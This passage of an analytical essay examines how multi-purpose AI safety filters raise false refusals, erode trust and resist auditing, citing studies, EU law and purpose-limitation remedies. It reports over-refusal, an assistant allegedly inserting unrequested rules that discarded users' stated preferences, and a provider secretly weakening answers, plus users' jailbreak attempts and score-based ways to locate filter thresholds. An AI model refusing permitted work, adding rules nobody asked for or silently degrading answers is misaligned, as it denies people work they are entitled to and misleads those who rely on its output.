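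The formula applies to each group separately, so adding categories makes such gaps more visible. If each of fourteen categories wrongly flags 0.3% of one group's requests and 0.1% of everyone else's, the combined rate for that group is about 4.1%. A wrong flag then appears in 57% of that group's 20-request sessions, compared with 24% for everyone else.

Audits of moderation services have found similar inequalities in how they treat speech about minority groups. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann et al., 2025) tested five commercial services, including OpenAI's, with about five million queries. The services often treated words for a group, such as "black", as signs of hate speech. They missed hateful messages in coded language, but wrongly blocked many reclaimed slurs, counter-speech, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, who are among those a hate category is meant to protect.

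Some of the bias comes from the people who label training examples. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. Annotators became less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers pointed out its probable dialect.

These audits studied social media posts, and chatbot requests may differ. The audits are still relevant because nearly every safety taxonomy includes hate and harassment, and because a company that adds a political category will need to label arguments about the same groups. A victim who asks a chatbot to help report racist abuse has to quote it. A filter that reacts to the quoted words will refuse the request but allow a politely worded insult.

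### The missing experiment

Almost no study adds purposes to a filter one at a time while holding everything else fixed. Successive versions of a guard model differ in size and training data as well as taxonomy. Production figures from different companies reflect different users and thresholds. The method for calculating the cumulative rate of wrong refusals is sound, but the rate for each category and the overlap between categories are mostly guesses.

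Hoover and colleagues came close to measuring the effect of an added purpose in one comparison, although this was not their main aim. In one stage of training, they gave one version of a four-billion-parameter model 40,000 safety examples and another version the same number plus 40,000 examples about house rules. Adding the house rules lowered the F1 score on WildGuard, a benchmark of harmful requests and answers, from 79.6% to 74.5%, and raised the score on house rules from 33.3% to 71.8%.

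This suggests that adding a new purpose can make a filter worse at its old one, even when the old one keeps all its training examples. But in a second stage of training, which used 11,000 prompts, the mixed version got only half as many safety prompts. The F1 score also doesn't show whether the lost points came from wrong refusals or missed harms. The result comes from one model on one benchmark, and another version of DynaGuard did well on both kinds of rule.

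A proper experiment would start with a guard model that has a single purpose, such as blocking help with weapons. Researchers would train further versions with two, four, eight and fourteen purposes, keeping the base model and the weapons examples the same. They would add the purposes in several random orders, because one vague category might cause most of the wrong refusals regardless of when it was added. A control version would get the same amount of extra text, all of it about weapons. If its wrong refusals rose as much as the other versions' did, the cause would be the length of the text rather than the variety of purposes.

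Researchers would need to test each version of the filter under two rules for setting thresholds. The first rule keeps every category at the threshold it would have alone, so any harm from adding categories would appear as extra refusals. The second sets a fixed limit on wrong flags across the whole filter, so the harm would appear as missed weapons requests. The researchers would report both kinds of error by language, dialect and profession, along with how often two categories wrongly flag the same request.

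The main difficulty is the number of harmless requests needed. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 0.40% from one of 0.50% by the usual statistical standards would take about 70,000 requests for each version of the filter, or fewer if every version judged the same requests. The sample of 5,000 conversations that Sharma and colleagues used would contain about 20 wrong flags at the lower rate and 25 at the higher, a difference too small to detect reliably. AI companies have enough traffic, and they could test each version without affecting anyone by running it alongside the live service, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their final filter for a month.

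## What scope expansion does to trust

A wrong refusal does more harm than withholding one answer if it also weakens the user's trust. The user may stop believing that a block marks a real danger, that an unblocked answer is the model's best, or that the provider's announcements give its true reasons. A filter can damage one of these beliefs without affecting the other two.

Expanding a filter's scope mainly weakens users' belief that a block signals real danger. Most people never ask for help with anything seriously harmful, so nearly every block they see is wrong, and they can't see the harm that the filter prevents elsewhere. If the same notice also appears for song lyrics and competitors' names, they have even less reason to read it as a sign of danger.

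If a company weakens, reroutes or rewrites answers without notice, users have some reason to doubt all of them, including those the filter never touched. When the fallback to a weaker model is visible, users know which answers came from that model and can take the rest at face value.

A provider's stated reason for a filter loses credibility when the filter serves an undisclosed purpose or the provider uses its flags in undisclosed ways. Microsoft's protected-material filter gives customers little cause for suspicion because its name and contract terms describe what it does. If Microsoft called the same filter a safety measure, customers would have good reason to ask whose safety it protected.

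### Explanations and partial help

Experiments on refusals mostly measure satisfaction, which overlaps only partly with trust. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one on technical limits and one on policy restrictions. The sample was small, about 105 people by a later paper's count. Participants found brief refusals with no reason more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else.

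Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans rate 3,840 prewritten answers. Each participant saw neutral questions and played someone with an assigned motive, such as a humorist collecting classic jokes or a person looking for jokes that would offend a group. The answers ranged from a flat refusal to full help. Partial help, which offered general information without usable details, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Refusals that gave a reason or suggested a related topic fell in between. The assigned motive had almost no effect, and participants preferred full help even when playing someone malicious.

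But the partial answers in this study were deliberately vague, with no mention that anything was missing. Zheng and colleagues say these answers created an "illusion of compliance". The closest transparent alternative, a refusal that suggested a safer related topic, scored worse. Participants rated each answer immediately, so the results don't show how they would have felt if they had discovered the omission. When Fable 5's users learned that Anthropic was secretly weakening some answers, many were furious. A company that chose its refusal style by satisfaction scores alone could therefore pick the one most likely to damage confidence in its answers.

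Explanations may also help less as refusals become more common. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions with prewritten answers. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the answers were refusals, and some groups also saw a reason for the refusals, such as conflicting information. In the groups with two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

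If this pattern holds for safety blocks, a company that adds categories will find it harder to offset the extra refusals with better explanations. But the refusals in the experiment cited a lack of reliable information rather than a policy. They were also 11% or 22% of the answers, far more than most users of a working filter would see, although a biologist using Fable 5 at launch would have seen more.

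In the same experiment, open refusals did not change how accurate participants thought the other answers were, which is somewhat reassuring. The experiment also shows that satisfaction is a poor substitute for trust, because participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones.

People are somewhat more forgiving of a refusal when they can see the danger in the request. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, refusals that cited technical limits 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. Ethical refusals lost 55% of the time when OpenAI's moderation service had not flagged the request, and 43% when it had. About 70% of the requests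 that drew an ethical refusal were unflagged, and many of these were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. These results fit the idea that blocking mild requests makes refusals look unjustified, although the votes show only which answer people preferred, not what they believed about later blocks.

### When users get no reason

Older chatbots often gave users no clue why they had refused a request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) counted 144 refusals without an explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 72% of them were identical. "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request" could be a reply to someone asking for a bomb recipe, a copyrighted song or a political joke. Newer models vary their wording more and give more reasons.

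Social media research shows how people respond to unexplained moderation. In 2019, Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it happened. Those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. These results do not prove that the explanations caused the difference, since moderators may explain the clearest cases more often.

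When people aren't told why something was blocked or removed, they make up their own reasons. Sarah Myers West found in 2018 that users whose posts or accounts had been removed often blamed political bias or reports from hostile users. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), the columnist Isackson described asking Gemini in French about a Russian journalist's remarks on unrest in Paris. Gemini refused, citing its safety filters, but answered a similar question in English. Isackson suspected corporate interests. A classifier that makes more mistakes in French could produce the same result, and a chatbot's account of its own filters is weak evidence either way. But a user who is given only "safety" as a reason can't rule out the commercial explanation.

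Disclosing a hidden filter does not necessarily restore trust. In another 2019 study, Eslami and colleagues interviewed 15 users of Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, after showing them that an algorithm was filtering reviews. Some planned to write reviews to suit the algorithm, and others intended to leave the site. The researchers also analysed online discussions by 242 users and found that people tended to defend or attack the filter according to how much they gained from it.

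### Suspicion of ordinary failures

Fable 5's hidden limits gave users a new possible explanation for any bad answer. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) worried about this despite running a small travel app rather than a frontier laboratory. The app used custom models for search and ranking, and Anthropic's examples did not clearly show where ordinary development ended, so Ready could not rule out a hidden restriction as the cause of a poor answer.

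Most users who suspected that the limits had caused a poor answer would usually have been wrong. Suppose Fable 5 answered 5% of requests poorly for ordinary reasons, and the limits spoiled every answer in the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic expected them to affect. The limits would account for only about one poor answer in 170. But if the classifier flagged a fifth of one developer's requests, the limits would cause five in six of that developer's poor answers. Users who didn't know how often their requests were flagged could not tell which case they were in.

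The limits also made some people doubt the company's reasons. Will Brown, of the AI start-up Prime Intellect, told reporters that Anthropic seemed to be saying "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research", according to The Decoder. A visible block would have resolved Ready's objection but not Brown's, and many of the critics had already accepted Fable 5's visible filters.

Suspicion was still easy to revive in November, five months after Anthropic made the limits visible. Claims that Claude was secretly sabotaging AI projects went viral (MadRobot, *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects*, 2026), and complaints soon spread to other kinds of work. Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage anything and attributed some of the recent reports to an overcautious model (Levytam, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, 2026).

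One complaint included details that outsiders could examine. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper, said Claude had added rules to the company's code that treated skin tone as a protected field. In one test, a member had marked light skin and blue eyes as very important, and the system discarded both preferences. Keeper estimated that about 6.5% of members who had written preferences about looks had lost them this way. Faisal (2026) reports in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* that the company had used a Google model to audit the code. The audit may well have found real edits, but it could not establish whether Anthropic had intended them, because a model that applied its ordinary caution about race too broadly could have written the same rules.

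Such reports show that people now consider deliberate weakening a possible cause of failure. They don't show how many users think so, because people who suspect sabotage have more reason to post than people who shrug off a bad answer. Viral claims also prompt others to reinterpret old failures, and nobody counts the similar failures that drew no complaint. No one can tell how much of November's suspicion came from the June episode, because some users might have blamed Anthropic anyway. The episode did make the denial less convincing, since Anthropic had hidden a limit before and users still couldn't check whether the denial was true.

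### Where blocked users go

Critics of broad filters often argue that wrong refusals drive people to less protected models or teach them to ignore warnings. Usage logs support part of this. Because a model's responses are partly random, it may refuse one user's request and answer an almost identical one from another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to compare how often refused and answered users sent another message. The logs covered 15 models, and the comparison included only requests that a moderation service had scored as at least slightly risky.

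For 13 combinations of a model and a group of users, Kireyev could measure precisely how a refusal affected whether users continued. In seven, a refusal reduced the share who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. GPT-4o's refusals reduced that share by 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample chosen to contain more risky requests, so the effect depends on the users as well as the model. The method works poorly for the strictest models. One version of Llama 2 refused 68% of risky requests, so too few comparable users had received an answer.

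Some users tried to get around refusals. In one group using GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. About 17% of these messages used tactics typical of jailbreaks, compared with about 5% of messages that followed an answer. The group included many unusually persistent people, and Kireyev warns that both sets of logs came from research platforms popular with enthusiasts and testers.

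In 2013, Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings and found that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about website certificates, but only about a quarter of those about malware and phishing. Certificate warnings often have harmless causes, so this gap is consistent with false alarms teaching people to ignore a warning. But Firefox users clicked through only a third of certificate warnings, so a warning's design and frequency probably matter too.

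There is much less evidence about displacement. Kireyev measured whether people continued a conversation, not whether they left the service or where they went. Someone who stopped might have opened a model without filters, searched the web or lost interest. Telling these apart would require records of the same people across several services.

If blocked users do move to other models, they could lose protections unrelated to the original block. Suppose a novelist gives up on a chatbot that keeps refusing violent scenes and downloads a model with no filters. If the novelist later becomes suicidal, the new model may not offer a helpline. The overly broad violence filter would then have weakened the novelist's protection against self-harm, although the company's own self-harm figures would look unchanged.

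### How much strictness users want

People can dislike being refused and still want strict filters. The experiments measure how people feel when their own requests are refused, whereas public opinion also reflects fear of what others might do. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Pasch also cites earlier research as evidence that users generally support safeguards against harmful content. But neither finding shows how many wrong refusals people would accept, or whether they would accept them to enforce a brand rule.

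Answering too readily can also damage trust. Ai2, an American AI research institute, uses the example of a user asking for the names of Earth's two moons. A model that names two spreads a falsehood, and a user who notices has a reason to doubt its other answers. The harm can be much worse if a chatbot encourages a suicidal user or helps someone plan an attack. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, critics said OpenAI had done too little in response to a flag.

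There is some evidence that bad news affects trust more than good news. In 1993, the psychologist Paul Slovic reported an experiment in which students rated imagined news about a nuclear power plant. They expected bad news to lower their trust more than good news would raise it. Slovic did not compare disasters with small inconveniences, but news of a disaster reaches far more people than a wrong refusal. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and a widely reported disaster lowers each user's trust by as much as one wrong refusal lowers the trust of the person refused. Preventing the disaster would then preserve as much trust as avoiding 100 million wrong refusals.

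That is a strong argument for strict filters against weapons, violence and self-harm, provided they prevent disasters. It gives almost no support to a ban on naming competitors, which prevents no comparable harm. Such a ban could even make users less willing to tolerate the stricter filters, if they can't tell which rule has blocked them.

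## Why mixed purposes are hard to audit

When users can't tell whether a filter protects the public or the company, an independent auditor could check on their behalf. The auditor would need a statement of what the filter is for, a dated copy of its policy, test requests with agreed answers, error rates for each category, and a record of what the filter did. A company that uses one score or one refusal message for several purposes makes all of these harder to get or use.

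### What a single verdict hides

An auditor can't calculate a filter's false positive rate without knowing everything the filter is meant to block. Suppose an airline's chatbot has a filter that blocks questions about weapons and questions that name competitors, and gives the same refusal for both. An auditor sends 1,000 questions unrelated to weapons, and the chatbot refuses 30. If the auditor assumes the filter is meant to block only weapons questions, all 30 refusals count as errors, and the false positive rate is 3%. But if 25 of the refused questions named a competitor and none of the other questions did, those 25 refusals were correct, and the chatbot wrongly refused only 5 of the remaining 975 questions, or about 0.5%.

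In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three moderation systems on real therapy sessions. They describe chatbot guardrails as serving both liability and safety purposes, and a flag on a patient's account of self-harm could serve either.

The policy also needs a date. If the airline's chatbot refuses 60 of the same questions three months later, the filter may have become less accurate or the airline may have added a rule, and an auditor can't tell which from an undated policy.

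A filter's measured error rate depends on the test set, even when the filter has only one purpose. In their audit of five moderation services, Hartmann and colleagues found that OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless texts in one hate-speech collection and 41.1% in another. A company could truthfully publish either number. If a filter has several purposes, the auditor needs suitable examples for each.

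Combined error rates can hide the most serious failures. Suppose a test contains 990 mentions of competitors and 10 requests for help with weapons. A filter that catches 950 of the mentions and none of the weapons requests still catches 95% of violations.

A record of actions would help only if it included the reason for each one. For *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, a report for the British regulator Ofcom, Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023) interviewed social media platforms and their suppliers. Most platforms ran each post through many systems that tagged it, then used separate business rules to decide whether to block it or send it for review. Someone who sees only that a post was blocked can't tell which tag or rule led to it. Routine deletion can also leave internal investigators without the training data they need to trace a classifier's mistake.

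### Several possible causes of one refusal

A refusal can come from the trained model, an input filter, an output filter or a rule added by a business customer. The user may see the same apology in every case, but the cause determines who can fix the problem. Retraining a filter won't help if the model itself has learned to refuse, and complaining to the model's developer won't help if a business customer wrote the rule.

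The timing of a block is one clue to which filter caused it. A block that arrives before any text suggests an input filter, while an answer that stops midway, as ChatGPT's did when it reached the name "David Mayer", suggests an output filter.

The form of a refusal can also hint at whether the model or a separate filter produced it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that regularly asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Some refusals were ordinary sentences and others were error codes. The Chinese model DeepSeek sometimes returned "Content Exists Risk", and GPT-5 sometimes returned an error that OpenAI's documentation did not list. A fixed error suggests that software separate from the model blocked the request, but doesn't prove it, because Fable 5's own refusals carry the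 same code as its classifiers' blocks.

The stated reasons for refusals were less reliable. Length was the stated reason for about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals, including one for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet the researchers counted more than 380 cases in which the model had repeated a longer article. Copyright was the stated reason for other refusals, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying. An auditor who sorted refusals by stated reason could therefore mistake a political restriction for a technical limit.

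Testing the components separately works better. Dai and colleagues sent the same pages to OpenAI's models and to its moderation service. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. There was no similar rise for GPT-5 or the moderation service, so the cause was probably in GPT-4.1 or something attached to it. The researchers could not tell whether OpenAI intended the change.

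If a model is openly available, a tester can also run a copy without the developer's filters and compare it with the developer's online service. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that the same model can behave differently in these two settings. If the model refuses a request only online, the refusal probably comes from something the developer added to the service. Outsiders can't make this comparison for closed models such as Claude.

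### Paired prompts and repeated runs

In a paired-prompt test, the tester changes one feature of a request and keeps the rest the same. Each attempt starts a new conversation with the same language, location and account settings. The tester sends both versions many times because a model's answers are partly random. The test also includes a control request that the filter should never block.

When refusals on abortion rose in September 2025, Dai and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 by sending it four pages 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times. It had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular tests. It never refused the control page, "Skilled worker". Zero refusals in 100 attempts means the true refusal rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. The researchers concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased.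 Texas legislators had just passed a bill allowing lawsuits against distributors of abortion medication, but the researchers had no evidence that this was the cause.

Hartmann and colleagues used pairs on a larger scale, comparing a word for a minority group with a word for the corresponding majority in about 35,000 sentence pairs. On average, every service gave words for gay, lesbian and other LGBTQ people higher hate scores than their counterparts. The rest of the sentence stayed the same, so the difference could not have come from nastier test sentences about those groups.

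Comparing pairs of requests can also help testers separate purposes. Suppose a chatbot refuses to print a violent song that is still in copyright. The tester can ask for a gentle song in copyright, a violent one out of copyright and a gentle one out of copyright. If the chatbot refuses both copyrighted songs and prints the others, copyright is the likely trigger. If it refuses only the original song, violence and copyright may each have added to a shared score. Either way, the tester learns what triggers the block, but not which component acted or why the company wanted the rule.

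### Television scripts and exposed scores

Testers can learn more from a service that reports a separate score for each category. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (2024), Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues studied ChatGPT's filter as it was in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from plot summaries of 1,392 episodes of 100 popular American television shows, then sent the scripts to OpenAI's moderation service.

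The service flagged about 18% of the generated scripts and 69% of 81 real ones, mostly for violence. It flagged half of the real scripts from shows rated TV-PG, which means only that a show may be unsuitable for younger children. But the real scripts were roughly twenty times as long as the generated ones, so they had many more chances to cross a threshold.

Because the service returned a score and a verdict for every category, the team could place each threshold between the highest score that passed and the lowest score that was flagged. The threshold was about 0.62 for violence and between 0.009 and 0.014 for self-harm instructions. The thresholds may differ because a miss is more harmful in one category than in the other, although scores from different categories may not be comparable.

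A single safe-or-unsafe verdict would have hidden these differences. GPT-4 itself also refused to write some of the scripts, and those refusals came with no category or score to examine. These models are now obsolete, but the same problem arises whenever a company moves restrictions from a separate filter into a model's training.

### Audits of political answers

Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the 2024 European and American elections. Gemini refused 98% of the election prompts, while ChatGPT refused few. For Copilot, they wrote 100 questions, translated them into nine other languages and sent each one twice. Copilot refused 93% of the English questions about the European election but 23% of the Greek ones.

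The same audit shows why it matters to compare closely matched prompts. In one test across five languages, Copilot refused 91% of prompts with American election terms and 72% of those with European ones. But on 20 questions that differed only in details such as "US" and "EU", the gap was two percentage points.

Three months later, Copilot's refusal rate for English questions about the European election had fallen from 90% to 30%. The researchers found this only because they happened to repeat the test. They considered strict refusals safer than wrong answers about voting, so the fall was not necessarily an improvement. Copilot's web page code suggested that a separate filter caused the refusals, but the reason for the change remained unclear.

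Other researchers have had to guess whether refusals were deliberate. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favourably Americans viewed the 2024 presidential candidates. One Claude model refused for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. The paper only conjectures that such refusals were intentional safeguards.

A harmless control topic can reduce this uncertainty. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems and randomly assigned a political identity to the user. Every system accommodated the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda therefore attributes their restraint on political topics to policy rather than an inability to accommodate users. Such a policy could still operate through training, a filter or hidden instructions.

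Counting refusals can also miss the problem entirely. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* describes models that refused nothing but gave heavily steered answers. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it instead called the island an "inalienable part of China". Auditors have to read answers to find such cases, and automated readers make mistakes. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, AI judges reported political framing two to three times as often as people did.

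### Finding rare and silent interventions

Anthropic expected Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development to affect 0.03% of traffic. If a filter acts on a share q of requests, the chance that n random requests all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting the filter at least once, a tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

If a filter acts on 0.03% of requests, an auditor would need about 10,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it act at least once, and about 333,000 to collect 100 examples. The requests would also have to be a random sample of real traffic, which only the company has. An outsider who sent 10,000 questions about recipes and holidays would probably never trigger a filter aimed at people who train language models.

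A tester can prove that a filter exists from a single visible block, but has to compare success rates to detect secretly weakened answers. Suppose a model normally completes 80% of a type of task, but only 70% when the company weakens it. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the difference takes about 290 weakened attempts and 290 normal ones. With 0.03% of traffic affected, a random sample would need nearly a million requests to include 290 weakened answers, and the tester would not know which ones they were. The tester would also need access to the same model without the limit, which the company may not provide.

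Targeted tests are far more efficient. If the filter flags 20% of detailed questions about training frontier models, a tester who asks 14 of them has a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. To look for silent weakening, testers could write equally difficult programming tasks about training language models and about simulating weather, then give both sets to several companies' models. If only one model did much worse on the language-model tasks, either a hidden limit or a gap in its training could plausibly explain the difference.

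The effect can be small even in a targeted test. If the classifier flags only a fifth of the language-model tasks, the success rate falls from 80% to 78%, and the tester needs about 6,500 tasks of each kind to detect the drop. Testers also have to know which subject to try, and Fable 5's launch post did not mention this one.

Repeated testing is expensive too. Dai and colleagues estimated that running AI Watchman weekly on DeepSeek and two OpenAI models would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year in fees. Repeating each request to measure random variation could multiply that cost by a hundred.

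### What European law requires

Two EU laws could give auditors some of this information. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and the AI Act includes duties for companies that develop general-purpose models.

| Duty | What it could reveal | Does it reach AI filters? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA statement of reasons | The rule behind a particular restriction, and whether software applied it | Rarely, because it covers content and accounts on hosting services |
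| DSA transparency report | The purposes and possible error rates of automated moderation | Partly, because the definition of moderation concerns content from users |
| DSA risk assessment and independent audit | Whether a very large service manages its risks, including risks to free expression | Yes for ChatGPT's search function, once the new duties apply |
| AI Act model documentation | A model's capabilities and limitations | Partly, but regulators and developers receive it, not the public |
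| AI Act duties on systemic risk | Whether safeguards reduce severe dangers | Yes for a weapons filter, but not for a brand rule |

A statement of reasons would solve much of the attribution problem, but the DSA was written for services that handle other people's content. As Stanusch and colleagues point out, its definition of moderation covers information "provided by recipients of the service". A chatbot's refusal fits that definition less well than an account suspension does, because the refusal withholds an answer that the model would have written.

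On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was now a "Very Large Online Search Engine". Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because one of the ways it answers prompts is by searching the web. OpenAI has four months to meet the additional duties, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026), so they should apply from about the end of December.

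*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists risk assessments, independent audits and data access among the duties for ChatGPT's search function. Data access could let approved researchers study records they can't reconstruct from outside. But it is unclear how far the duties extend to conversations that involve no search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service. Designation also doesn't guarantee that outsiders will hear about changes. For example, Copilot was already covered through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, when it began refusing fewer election-related prompts.

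Separate moderation services can escape duties to share data with researchers. Hartmann and colleagues noted that Google had to give researchers data about its very large platforms, but that its subsidiary Jigsaw did not have to do so for Perspective API.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them for noncompliance. A company that relies on a filter to prevent weapons development may have to show that the filter works. The Act doesn't require the company to publish the filter's false positive rate or explain each refusal to the user, but it entitles businesses that build on a model to documentation of its limitations, which arguably should include any deliberate weakening.

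The two laws also overlap. Stanusch and colleagues cite an explanatory passage in the AI Act about models built into designated search engines. If the service complies with the DSA, the model is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding risk duties, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Regulators may therefore have to decide which law governs each purpose of a ChatGPT filter.

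### How much secrecy a filter needs

Companies have a good reason to keep some details private, because published rules can help attackers. In the television audit, Mahomed and colleagues used scores to locate OpenAI's thresholds. An attacker could use the same scores to reword a request until it fell just below a threshold. For a weapons filter, publishing live scores, detailed rules for borderline cases or a list of successful bypasses could do serious harm.

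There is much less reason to withhold the rest of the information an auditor needs. An attacker gains little from learning that a filter covers copyright, when the company added that category, or how many harmless requests the filter blocked last month. Companies already disclose some of this without apparent serious harm. Meta publishes Llama Guard's full taxonomy, and Anthropic tells developers whether a block concerned cybersecurity or biology.

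Hartmann and colleagues offer Perspective API as a counterexample to the argument for secrecy, since its developer, Jigsaw, published performance figures and advice on setting thresholds. The comparison is limited, because evading a comment filter usually does less damage than evading a weapons filter. But the example still shows that a moderation company can explain its errors without publishing everything about its system.

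The DSA lets a company remove information from the public version of its audit report if publishing it would create serious security weaknesses, but the company must give the full version to the Commission. This works best when the company keeps rules with different purposes separate. If weapons and brand rules share one confidential policy, the company can withhold both by citing the danger of helping attackers, although that danger justifies secrecy only for the weapons rules.

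## Ways to keep a filter to its purpose

One remedy for function creep is to keep weapons rules separate from brand rules. Others limit how a company may reuse flags, make changes to a filter visible, or exempt people whose legitimate work the filter blocks.

### Purpose limitation

Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets organisations collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". They may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. A flag attached to someone's account is personal data, so the rule applies to it.

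Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, when neither the person's consent nor a specific law authorises it. Suppose a European chatbot company flags messages about suicide to show a helpline number. Its advertising team then asks for the stored flags, either to show those users adverts for a paid therapy app or to keep all adverts out of their conversations.

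| Factor | Showing therapy adverts | Keeping adverts out |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Weak, because one offers help and the other sells something | Closer, because both aim to avoid harming a distressed user |
| Context | The user expected help, not marketing | Few users would be surprised |
| Nature of the data | Health data, which has extra legal protection | The same |
| Consequences | Someone in crisis may buy unsuitable treatment | The user sees no adverts |
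| Safeguards | Replacing names with codes helps little, because the advert must still reach that person | The company can use the flag immediately and then delete it |

The first use is almost certainly incompatible, so the company would need the users' explicit consent. The second would probably pass this test, but the company would still have to meet the GDPR's separate conditions for handling health data.

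How well a filter keeps to its purpose depends largely on how precisely the company first stated that purpose. The *Special Collection on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from the United Nations' crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), cites European regulators' advice that "law enforcement per se" is too broad to count as one specified purpose. "Safety" is just as broad. By that standard, Anthropic's pledge not to use stored business conversations for "any non-safety-related purpose" was too vague. Anthropic could have named a more specific purpose, such as detecting attacks spread across many requests. It would then have had to justify separately any use of the data to retrain classifiers or look for distillation.

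Purpose limitation does little to prevent new categories, because a company can add song lyrics to a filter's taxonomy without keeping any new records about users. Legislation can also override it. Banks collect transaction data to process payments, but money-laundering laws require them to search it for signs of crime. UNICRI argues that this legal basis leaves no room to consider whether the search is necessary and proportionate. A law that required chatbot companies to report violent users could similarly override purpose limits on their filters' flags.

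In *Updating purpose limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) argue that data protection law is hardly effective for AI in practice, partly because of weak enforcement. They propose extending purpose limitation to trained models, including models that contain no personal data. Under that rule, the chatbot company might have to justify selling its suicide classifier to an insurer, even if it handed over no user records.

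### Reviews and limits in the software

Koops suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on data protection law. According to Kornweitz, Koops wants the people responsible for a system to review regularly how it functions and discuss the effects of possible creep. If its function has changed, they should argue that the change fits the system's purpose and, where needed, make the change more acceptable. This would provide the debate that Koops finds missing in function creep.

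If OpenAI had held such a review in public, it would have had to defend extending safety routing from acute distress to emotional topics in general, and to do so before users discovered the model switches in September 2025. But the company would have been reviewing itself, and nobody outside could have made it hold the review or act on the result.

Stefano Fantin, Plixavra Vogiatzoglou and two colleagues want limits that are harder to ignore. Their chapter in the UNICRI collection is about predictive policing, software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved. They propose that developers and police agree in advance which data the system needs and which crimes it covers, then build those limits into the software. If it was unclear whether a new use was compatible with the original purpose, the system would pause until people had assessed it.

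*Designing for data protection* describes a related engineering method that uses a system's purpose to guide its design. An AI company could apply this to a filter by deleting a suicide flag as soon as the helpline number appears, so that no flag remains for advertisers to request. If the company has to keep the flag, it can store the flag's purpose with it and set the database to reject queries from other departments. Anthropic is building a similar limit for business customers by leaving the monitoring data in storage those customers control.

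Software limits might have stopped Danish police from using their DNA database against burglars in 2000, but only if the designers had built in the law's purpose, which was to solve serious crimes. The software would then have rejected the burglary profiles, and the police would have had to ask Parliament first. Software that followed only the wording of the law would have had the same loophole as the law.

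Kornweitz objects that pausing a system can hurt people who depend on it, such as someone waiting for official documents. Similarly, if a filter paused before warning the police of an imminent attack, people could die. The limits also depend on controls over who can change the code. If one product manager can edit a flag's permitted uses, the software offers little more protection than a promise not to expand them. Requiring approval from someone outside the product team would strengthen the limit.

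### Separate filters for separate purposes

Under full separation, each purpose has its own classifier, threshold, label and error report. The company sets each threshold according to how serious mistakes are for that purpose. The label shows the user which rule caused the block, so a block for naming a competitor is never presented as a safety block.

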